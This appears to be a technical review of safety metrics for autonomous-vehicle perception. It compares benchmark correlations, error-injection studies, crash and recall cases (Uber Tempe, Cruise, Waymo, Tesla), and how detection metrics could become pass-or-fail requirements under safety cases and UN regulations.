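The collision term falls if the plan leads to a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault, and the road term falls if the plan leaves the drivable area. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM results with closed-loop driving scores from Bench2Drive. They found complete results for eight methods.

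| Method | Collision term | Progress | NAVSIM composite | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

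The composite had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision term. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods for the older measure, distance from the human path. The values in their table give −0.14, but with so few methods neither figure differs reliably from zero.

The correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence about how much avoiding collisions matters. The Bench2Drive driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, so a vehicle that stops and never continues scores badly even if it hits nothing. The collision terms also span less than two points, so they can explain little of the difference in driving scores. Removing one method, SafeDrive, which has the best collision term but only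 the fifth-best driving score, raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and is penalized for being slow, but this doesn't fit their description of the data. They say they used a version of Bench2Drive's rules that relaxes the time limit and reports speed violations separately from the driving score.

Eight methods are also too few to show which formula is best. Multiplying only the collision, road and progress terms gives 0.90, and so does adding the road and progress terms. The methods differ in their cameras, networks and training data, and repeated runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points in driving score. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 switch order between the two benchmarks, but they are only 6 points apart.

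*iPad* (2025) avoids some of these differences by comparing 20 training checkpoints from each of two versions of the same model. NAVSIM-style progress and overall scores correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance, but the collision and time-to-collision terms correlated negatively. *iPad* suggests that this happens because road users in the open-loop test never react to the ego vehicle. For example, if the ego vehicle merges into a gap, the recorded car behind may appear to hit it, although a real driver would slow down.

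### Injecting errors on purpose

Correlations across existing models can't show which errors are dangerous. Schreier and colleagues found that adding heading accuracy to AP weakened its correlation with the driving score. Yet a planner drove clearly worse when Tanaka and colleagues rotated the objects it was given by 7.5 degrees. These results can both be right, because if all the detectors in a study make similar heading errors, those errors can't explain why some detectors lead to more crashes than others, even if the errors are very dangerous.

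A perception error model lets researchers change one kind of error at a time. It replaces the sensors and the detector in a simulator:

model output = true objects + errors ≈ what the real perception system would report

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models from real data. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the annotations. They divided the vehicle's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10 m deep rings, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected, how likely a missed one is to be found again, and the typical errors in distance and direction. Where a combination had little data, they also used data from neighbouring ones.

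During a simulated drive, the model removes or shifts objects according to these probabilities, then passes the remaining objects to Apollo's planner. This avoids simulating realistic images or laser scans, which takes a lot of computing power and is still hard to do well.

The researchers compared a camera, a lidar and a combination of the two in three scenarios: a pedestrian stepping into the road, a slower vehicle ahead, and both together. They ran each sensor setup 500 times in each scenario and treated any gap below 1 m as seriously as a collision. With the camera model, the vehicle could not handle the pedestrian safely. They traced this to large position errors, which a detection rate alone would not have revealed.

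They also recorded the longest interval without a detection in each run. Two error models can have the same detection rate but different longest intervals, so any difference in collisions between them must come from how their misses cluster.

These conclusions depend on how accurate the error model is. Piazzoni and colleagues call a model valid if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system, and confirming this for a model based on real data requires physical tests. A weaker check is whether the modelled errors match the real ones in size and distribution. Their model never adds objects that aren't there, so it can't be used to measure needless braking. It also treats each object separately, although low sun could hide several pedestrians at once.

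Pham Cong and colleagues isolated perception differently in their closed-loop braking test. They used the detector's real output, and the program that steered and set the target speed had no information about other road users. Differences between versions therefore came from the detector's input, but the test doesn't cover situations where a vehicle has to steer around someone.

### Which metrics have faced a collision test?

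The table lists the strongest check published for each group of metrics.

| Metric | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP and NDS | collisions in two simulators | both correlate with collisions, with no reliable difference between them |
| AP weighted by inverse distance | collisions in CARLA, one planner | highest correlation, but a small sample |
| NDS-USC | collisions with one pedestrian in a simulated car park | highest correlation, but mostly versions of one detector |
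| Displacement of the plan | collisions in CARLA, one planner | weaker correlation than AP |
| EC-IoU as a training loss | planned paths in recorded traffic | 30% fewer collisions, open-loop |
| P-AP | a simulated driving score after shifting objects | responds to dangerous errors near the vehicle, too strict further away |
| PKL and TIP | human judgements of danger | people agree with them more often than with NDS |
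| *SURE-Val* relevance rule | predicted human driving | test rejects clearly bad rules |
| Critical AP | PKL | not tested against collisions |
| Volk score, Risk Ranked Recall, EPSM, FSR and MDR | no driving outcome | not tested against collisions |

Safety-aware metrics may well predict collisions better than average precision, but the evidence so far comes from two small simulation studies, one of them by the designers of the metric it tested. Nobody has tested whether the most elaborate danger weights predict collisions. Until someone does, a developer can use average precision or NDS to discard clearly weak detectors, but should compare the remaining ones in closed-loop driving.

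A more decisive study would use detectors of similar quality but unrelated design and pair each with several planners. It would compute the metrics on separate recordings and report both collisions per kilometre and needless braking. Simulated road users might still behave differently from real ones, and no published comparison uses crashes on public roads.

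## What do crashes and recalls show about which errors cause harm?

Investigators have reconstructed a few public-road crashes in enough detail to check whether a metric would have detected the fault. In several, the vehicle had detected the object it hit or the hazard it mishandled.

### Tempe, 2018: detected but never understood

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, but there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the system tracked her until the car hit her.

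The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The last column, calculated from the timeline's speeds, shows the constant braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, assuming no reaction time.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 |
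| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.6 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | along the next lane or stationary | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded those positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Each time it reclassified the woman walking towards the car's path, it therefore treated her as a new object standing beside that path. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB notes that it was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

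The planner then made things worse. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and by 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time required more than that. The software therefore suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. After the one-second delay, the software still calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

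Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. Removing the one-second pause would therefore have helped only a little. Recognising three seconds earlier that she was crossing would have left time for moderate braking.

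Slowing down might even have been enough. Volvo simulated its standard emergency brake, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. With ideal sensors, the brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because the slower car gave her time to move out of the way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h.

Many metrics would have missed the perception fault. Risk Ranked Recall does not use class, so the pedestrian would have counted as found as long as the boxes covered her. PKL's planner does not use class either, so correct boxes would have scored near zero, the best possible score, however often the class changed. The nuScenes rules require the right class, so they would have counted a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle or bicycle in frame after frame, but with no more weight than the same errors on a distant pavement. NDS measures velocity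 errors only on matched detections, so it would have left out the most dangerous consequence, which was that the system predicted a walking person would stand still.

A metric for this fault would have to follow each object over time. It could measure how often the object's class changes and the longest time that an object heading into the vehicle's path goes without a usable history. A planner-centric score would also reflect the fault if it included the vehicle's own path prediction.

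After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber, which already knew the crash in detail, told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

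On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It therefore drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

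All three were perception errors, but only the first was about detecting an object, so detection metrics don't cover the other two. The decision to move came from the planner, and a rule that keeps a car still after any contact with a person would have prevented the dragging despite all three errors.

Most danger scores would also fail here. Time to collision and braking demand indicate no danger when the closing speed is zero, which it is whether the car is standing still or dragging her along. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weight would be close to its maximum because she is near the car. But a score can include her only if she is in the ground truth, and annotations like those of nuScenes could easily leave out a person hidden under the car. A useful test would check whether the system keeps a person on its list of tracked objects until it has detected them moving away.

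### Phoenix, 2024: a pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the form a manufacturer files with the US regulator, says that such a collision could occur only if four conditions were met:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
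- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car keep clear.

The car had detected the pole, since it had given the pole a score, but it misjudged the consequences of hitting it. A detection metric would have counted the pole as correctly detected. Even EPSM, which accounts for severity, penalises only missed objects, so it would not have penalised this error.

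Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 100 times the damage score to hitting an object and a penalty of 10 to stopping early. If the pole is correctly scored at 0.9, the penalty for hitting it is 90 and the car stops. If it is wrongly scored at 0.05, the penalty is 5 and the car drives on. The wrong score changes stopping from 80 points better than hitting the pole to 5 points worse, so the TIP metric would register a large error of 85 points. The metric can detect this error only if the annotations include the correct damage score. Otherwise, the planner would use the same wrong score in both runs and choose the same action. A developer could also compare the assigned and annotated scores directly and penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

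Waymo left the cause field of the form blank. The perception system may have mistaken the pole for something softer, or it may have recognised the pole and applied a bad scoring rule. The first fault requires better training, and the second requires a different rule. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all 672 vehicles had the updates by 6 June 2024.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

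A recall over roadway barriers followed in May 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles running software older than the version released on 7 November 2024, six months before the company filed the recall.

The later recalls mostly concern what the vehicles did after they had detected something. The table shows where each stood in November 2026.

| Filed | Fault | Perception or planning | Position in November 2026 |
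|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | drove on while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out | mainly planning, as described | regulator is reviewing the fix |
| May 2026 | slowed but did not always stop for a flooded lane | planning | interim fix installed by the time of filing |
| June 2026 | drove at speed into freeway construction zones | either or both | freeway driving suspended |
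| November 2026 | entered closed freeway lanes | unclear | fix in development |
| November 2026 | mishandled manual traffic control at junctions | unclear | update completed |

In the school-bus case, the vehicles had stopped or were stopping, so they had responded to the bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault as moving off too early. A detection score for buses would not have revealed this fault, but a closed-loop test with a long stop would have, provided the test counted passing the bus as a failure even when nobody was hit.

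The first fix may not have worked. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a review covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. In one of the 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, so it doesn't prove that the violations have stopped.

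For flooding, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that a vehicle may slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a lane that could be impassable, which is a planning fault. The construction-zone recall is harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the vehicle may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A detection metric could register only the recognition failure.

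*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the recall over manual traffic control followed a collision involving a Waymo vehicle that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This suggests another failure of persistence, but the article doesn't establish whether the perception system lost the officer or the planner dropped the instruction. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

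### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD) relies only on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust degrades its view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the investigation's first stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

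NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. This coincided with a second perception fault, as the separate visibility check did not warn the driver in time.

Detection recall in fog and glare and the longest run of misses on a vehicle ahead would reveal the first fault. Detecting the second requires measuring how early the alert comes. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 104 m to stop. An alert about a stationary vehicle must therefore come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach it.

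According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the visibility check might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances resemble the Perception Characteristics Distance that Jiang and colleagues proposed. NHTSA also asked for the visibility check's thresholds and its counts of hits, misses and false alarms. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026.

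*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) reported that about 3.2 million vehicles were under investigation. It describes a Tesla that drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, that month and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash is not yet evidence about FSD's perception.

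### Phantom braking and its indirect cost

Needless braking slows a vehicle and can also lead developers to make it less responsive to real hazards. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second pause because false alarms could cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. These false alarms therefore contributed to the delay in responding to a real person.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about the same trade-off. The agency requests a list of every FSD change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and asks whether each change altered the rate of misses. A developer who reports only the fall in false detections could be hiding a rise in missed vehicles.

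Crash statistics rarely isolate the harm that perception errors directly cause. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Some of those drivers may have reacted too late when the test vehicle braked needlessly, but the NTSB's count doesn't separate these cases from ones caused by ordinary inattention.

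### Why these cases cannot give rates

Investigators look at events in which someone was hurt or a vehicle broke the law. To judge how dangerous an error is, researchers also need to know how often it happens without harm. Suppose a perception system changes its classification of a pedestrian at least once in 30% of all encounters with pedestrians, and in 6 of 10 crashes. The risk of a crash is then 3.5 times as high with a change as without one. If the classification changed in 60% of all encounters, the same 10 crashes would show no added risk. The Tempe report describes a single crash in detail, and for Uber's system the rate of such changes is not known for either encounters or crashes.

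The public documents also leave out most of what a metric needs. The NTSB's timeline lists changes of class and predicted path, but not the boxes or their confidences, so nobody can calculate AP or EC-IoU from it. Koopman (2024) had to work from a redacted version of Exponent's 86-page analysis of the Cruise crash, and Stanford CIS (2024) calls the redactions heavy. The public's first information about that crash was also incomplete. According to a statement by Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had not told officials at a meeting the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Waymo's report on the pole omits the damage score and the number of similar poles its cars had avoided.

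Even the number of crashes can be uncertain. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, the agency asks for the monthly distance driven with FSD, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes.

Developers can still use crashes and recalls to test a metric. In a simulator, they can change the class assigned to a crossing pedestrian every half second, hide a person under a stationary car, or give a pole the damage score of a cardboard box. If the vehicle then hits someone or something but the metric's score doesn't change, the metric does not cover that fault.

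## How does a metric become a pass-or-fail requirement?

Until someone sets a limit, a metric can only rank detectors. If detector A misses 2% of pedestrians and detector B misses 3%, A is better, but both may be too dangerous to use. Ceccarelli and Montecchi designed critical average precision for ranking. Volk and colleagues state that even a good grade on their scale doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle, and Gamerdinger and colleagues say the same of EPSM.

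The pass-or-fail limit has to come from how much harm people will accept. Mori and colleagues point out that laws and norms describe how a vehicle should behave but don't specify how well it must perceive. Datasets therefore often serve as the requirement, although nobody derived them from safety needs. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the same gap. Perception should provide information "in sufficient quality" about all relevant road users, but a tester cannot check that until someone defines "sufficient" and "relevant".

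### From collisions per hour to misses per encounter

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, derive perception requirements from crash risk. For each scenario, the requirement should state a detection range and set limits on uncertainty and timing. The following calculation uses invented round numbers:

- Missed road users may cause at most one collision per million hours of driving.
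- Ten times an hour, the vehicle meets a road user whom it would hit if it didn't respond. The limit is therefore one collision per 10 million encounters.
- One dangerous miss in ten ends in a collision, because the other person usually gets out of the way. The limit is therefore one dangerous miss per million encounters.

A dangerous miss is one that lasts until the vehicle can no longer avoid the road user by itself. Directly testing the limit on how often these misses may occur would take about three million encounters without one, so engineers try to divide the limit into parts they can test separately.

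If the vehicle responds when either a camera or a lidar detects the road user, each sensor is allowed to miss one road user in 1,000, provided their misses are independent. But if 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both sensors miss, such as dense fog, the limit for each sensor drops to about one in 10,000. If the shared fraction is 10%, the limit is about one in 100,000. Responding to either sensor also means the vehicle brakes for false detections from both.

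The permitted miss rate also depends on how long misses last. Suppose a miss is dangerous only if it lasts through all five frames of the final half-second in which braking would still help. The table shows how many single frames the detector may miss in that case.

| Chance that a miss continues in the next frame | Permitted share of missed frames |
|---|---|
| same as in any other frame (independent misses) | 6.3% |
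| 50% | 0.0016% |
| 90% | 0.00015% |

The tolerable collision rate is the same in every row, yet the permitted miss rate varies by a factor of about 40,000. A requirement such as "recall of at least 95%" therefore means little unless it also specifies how misses may cluster.

### A safety case for a stopped car

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues criticise earlier safety cases for not linking claims about the vehicle's safety to claims about its neural networks' performance. One template contains a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument connecting the two.

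Their own template connects them with a formula like the one for expected harm, but with upper limits instead of estimates. For each hazard, it multiplies the exposure to the scenario, the chance of a dangerous error sequence and the chance that the sequence causes a crash. It adds these products together, plus an allowance for any hazards the analysis missed. Engineers can work downwards from a tolerable crash rate, dividing it among the hazards, or upwards from test results. After retraining the detector, they only have to remeasure its error rates, because the rest of the argument stays the same.

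In the worked example, a vehicle with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and a crash requires at least 14 missed frames, as in the earlier example. Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed a car ahead in KITTI recordings, separately for ordinary and crowded scenes.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
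| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Share of all scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the shares in the last row shows that at most about one approach in 10,000 is dangerous. The example assumes a stopped car every 500 m, or 80 an hour at this speed, and counts every dangerous approach as a crash. That gives a maximum of one crash per 125 hours, about 8,000 times the limit in the invented budget above.

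Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of this figure, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. Their share is so large because testing only 67 crowded frames leaves a wide margin of error. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same 4.5% miss rate, the same detector's limit would have fallen to about one crash per 1,100 hours. A detector can therefore fail a requirement because there is too little evidence, and the calculation shows which evidence to collect first.

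The result is an upper limit only if misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that they are not independent for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, the frame miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a dangerous approach would also rise by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the total calculated for all cars. The example also covers only missed detections of one kind of hazard and assumes that the rest of the system works as designed.

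### From a confusion matrix to the probability of stopping

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector reports each class for each true class. They make a separate matrix for each 10 m band of distance and combine the matrices with a model of how the car reacts. A program then calculates the probability that the car meets its requirement.

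Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and the detector gets one look in each of three distance bands.

| Distance | Pedestrian found | Pedestrian missed | What the car does if it finds the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m | 80% | 20% | slows down |
| 10 to 20 m | 95% | 5% | slows down if it is still fast |
| 0 to 10 m | 99% | 1% | stops if it is already slow |

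After a miss, the car keeps its speed. If it is still fast at the last look, it cannot stop in time.

Engineers can write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

□ (pedestrian waiting and car at the stop line → speed = 0)

The box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies". The car's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. This chain is small enough to solve by hand:

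- The car is slow before the last look unless the detector missed the pedestrian twice: 1 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.99.
- It then stops if the last look succeeds: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980.

If the requirement is a 99.9% probability of stopping, this detector fails. Even perfect detection within 10 m would raise the probability only to 99%, because the car is still going too fast to stop in 1% of approaches. To pass, engineers would have to reduce the chance of missing the pedestrian twice and the chance of missing them at the last look, each from 1% to about 0.05%.

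With equal numbers of pedestrians in each band, a single matrix for all distances would have an average detection rate of 91.3% and give a predicted probability of stopping of only 90.6%. In tests by Badithela and colleagues, separating the distances roughly doubled the calculated probability at low speeds.

They also counted scenes instead of people, because finding one member of a group is enough to make the car stop. Within 10 m, the camera-based detector YOLOv3 found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). Of the 81 images with pedestrians but no other objects at that distance, it detected a pedestrian in 22 (27%). Counting this way is safe only if stopping for one person also protects the others, which isn't the case when two pedestrians are on different crossings and the detector finds only the further one.

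The car in their example had only about a 20% chance of meeting its requirements, even at the lowest maximum speed. The researchers had used no tracker and a detector trained on other images, since they wanted to demonstrate the method. With simulated detectors that found more than 99% of pedestrians, the chance was close to 100%.

The method can also cover needless stops. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), an earlier version, includes a requirement that forbids the car from stopping for anything other than a pedestrian. A slow car met it with a probability of 13/15, because the detector mistook the object for a pedestrian in 2 of 15 cases. The 2023 version ignores detections where the dataset has no annotated object, so a pedestrian falsely detected on an empty road would not count.

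Like the lidar example, the Markov chain treats each look as independent. Suppose instead that every pedestrian the detector misses at 10 to 20 m is one it also missed further away, perhaps because of dark clothing, and that the same holds between the last two bands. A detection at the first look then never makes up for a miss at the second, and the car stops in 95% of approaches instead of 98%. The three matrices are the same in both cases, so engineers also need to follow individual pedestrians from band to band to tell the cases apart.

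### Human perception as the standard

The 2021 review mentions human perception as another possible reference. Testers could measure how far away attentive drivers notice a pedestrian and require the detector to do at least as well. People already accept human drivers on the road, so this standard is easy to explain. It could also help where nobody can write a precise rule, such as one for recognising a person half hidden behind a van.

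Requiring a detector to match human drivers can be too lenient or too strict. Suppose attentive drivers notice a pedestrian at 35 m on an unlit road and at 70 m by day. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle at 80 km/h needs 46 m to stop, so a detector that only matches human drivers at night would notice the pedestrian too late. At 30 km/h the vehicle needs only 9 m, so a detector with a daytime range far below 70 m could still be safe.

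Mori and colleagues avoid both problems by starting from the minimum behaviour required of the vehicle, but their approach needs an explicit rule for every situation. Using human performance as the reference instead requires deciding which humans to test, because an average driver, an alert professional and the best of 100 drivers would each set a different limit.

### What the standards and UN rules require

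Three technical standards guide the evidence for such arguments, and none of them prescribes a detection metric or a maximum miss rate:

- ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria, which they define themselves.
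- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with AI in road vehicles. It guides developers in deriving safety requirements for an AI component and its data, and in collecting evidence that the component meets them.
- UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists topics that the case must address.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a text that countries may incorporate into their own law.

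Both rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and its monitoring of vehicles in service. At a March 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts depended more on these "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes a duty to detect and respond to relevant objects but mentions no quantitative performance requirements. The later amendments to Regulation No. 185 that GlobalAutoRegs lists concern numbering, fallback and data recording, and give no sign of a new detection threshold.

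A guidance document submitted to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026 explains how to structure a safety case and report on vehicles in service. An earlier draft described by GlobalAutoRegs defines thresholds that determine which critical events a manufacturer must report, but they don't limit how many objects a detector may miss.

More specific rules may follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has requested a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. China's representative told the January meeting that China was basing a national regulation on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

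A regulation can also make some requirements stricter than others. Under the UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, a system must always meet some requirements, including in every relevant test, while other requirements allow for the system's limits. These allowances are easier to defend in driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for the vehicle, than in a driverless car.

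### One score or several limits?

The main argument for using one score is that the decision to release a vehicle is yes or no. Volk and colleagues chose a single score because it is easy to compare and allows a fast assessment. A report with 30 separate figures also lets a developer emphasize the flattering ones.

The main argument against a single score is that, as in any average, a strength can offset a dangerous weakness. If each condition had its own limit, a detector that performed badly in fog would fail, and nobody would have to decide how much clear-weather recall makes up for a miss in fog.

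Separate limits also make it more likely that a good detector will fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting more data for each limit or by setting limits only on the few quantities that matter most. They can then use a single score to choose among the detectors that pass.

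*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses fixed rules for some aspects of driving and statistical measures for others, so that a vehicle may deviate slightly from driving norms in a critical situation. Perception requirements could also combine the two. A fixed rule could forbid losing a pedestrian in the lane for more than half a second in any staged test, and a statistical limit could cover misses in ordinary traffic.

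### Who sets the weights?

A score that combines different kinds of harm has to weigh them against each other. Suppose that, for every 100 million km driven, a new software version prevents one serious injury but causes 1,000 more scraped bumpers. The new version is better if an injury counts as much as 10,000 scrapes, but worse if it counts as much as 100. The software in the vehicle uses similar values, such as the damage score it assigned to the utility pole that a Waymo car hit in Phoenix.

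Developers know best what their vehicles can do, and they can adjust the weights as the technology changes, but they benefit from weights that let their vehicle pass. A regulator answers to the public, including pedestrians who never chose to take part, and can apply the same weights to every company. But it may know less about the system and be slow to correct a bad choice. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must show that their system is safe enough, so they make the first proposal and the approving authority judges it.

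People who would rather not put a price on injuries could first limit the risk to people, then consider property and comfort only among the systems that meet the limit. This prevents a developer from trading injuries for smoother journeys, but it doesn't settle how low the limit should be. If developers had to reduce the risk to people as far as possible, however small the gain, the vehicle might brake so often that nobody would use it.

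The dispute over misses and needless braking is partly factual. Suppose one dangerous miss in ten injures someone, and one needless hard braking in 10,000 causes a rear-end crash that injures someone. Then one miss causes as many injuries, on average, as 1,000 needless hard brakings, and crash data could confirm or correct that ratio. Comparing injuries that differ in severity or affect different people also requires value judgments, as does weighing delay and discomfort against safety.

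Developers choose weights even when they don't state them. If a developer could prevent one more dangerous miss by accepting 500 more needless hard brakings and decides not to, it has treated the miss as less bad than the 500 brakings. Publishing the weights would let others challenge them.

### Does a published threshold invite tuning to the test?

A published threshold gives engineers a target, holds competitors to the same standard and lets outsiders check a regulator's decisions. Without one, two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) names trust among governments, industry and the public as an aim of the new rules, and a common limit could help build that trust.

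The objection to a pass-or-fail limit is that developers will improve the measured figure without making the vehicle safer. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose the limit is a miss rate of 1%, and a developer has 20 versions of a detector that all miss 1.2%. In a test of 10,000 encounters, each version has about a 3 to 4% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one version passes, and the developer will submit that one.

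A regulator can publish the threshold but keep the test scenes secret, replace them regularly and limit the number of attempts, much as the VOC organisers did in their contest. But a developer who fails a secret test cannot check whether the annotations were wrong or whether the test included situations the vehicle would never meet. An independent reviewer with access to the scenes could check both.

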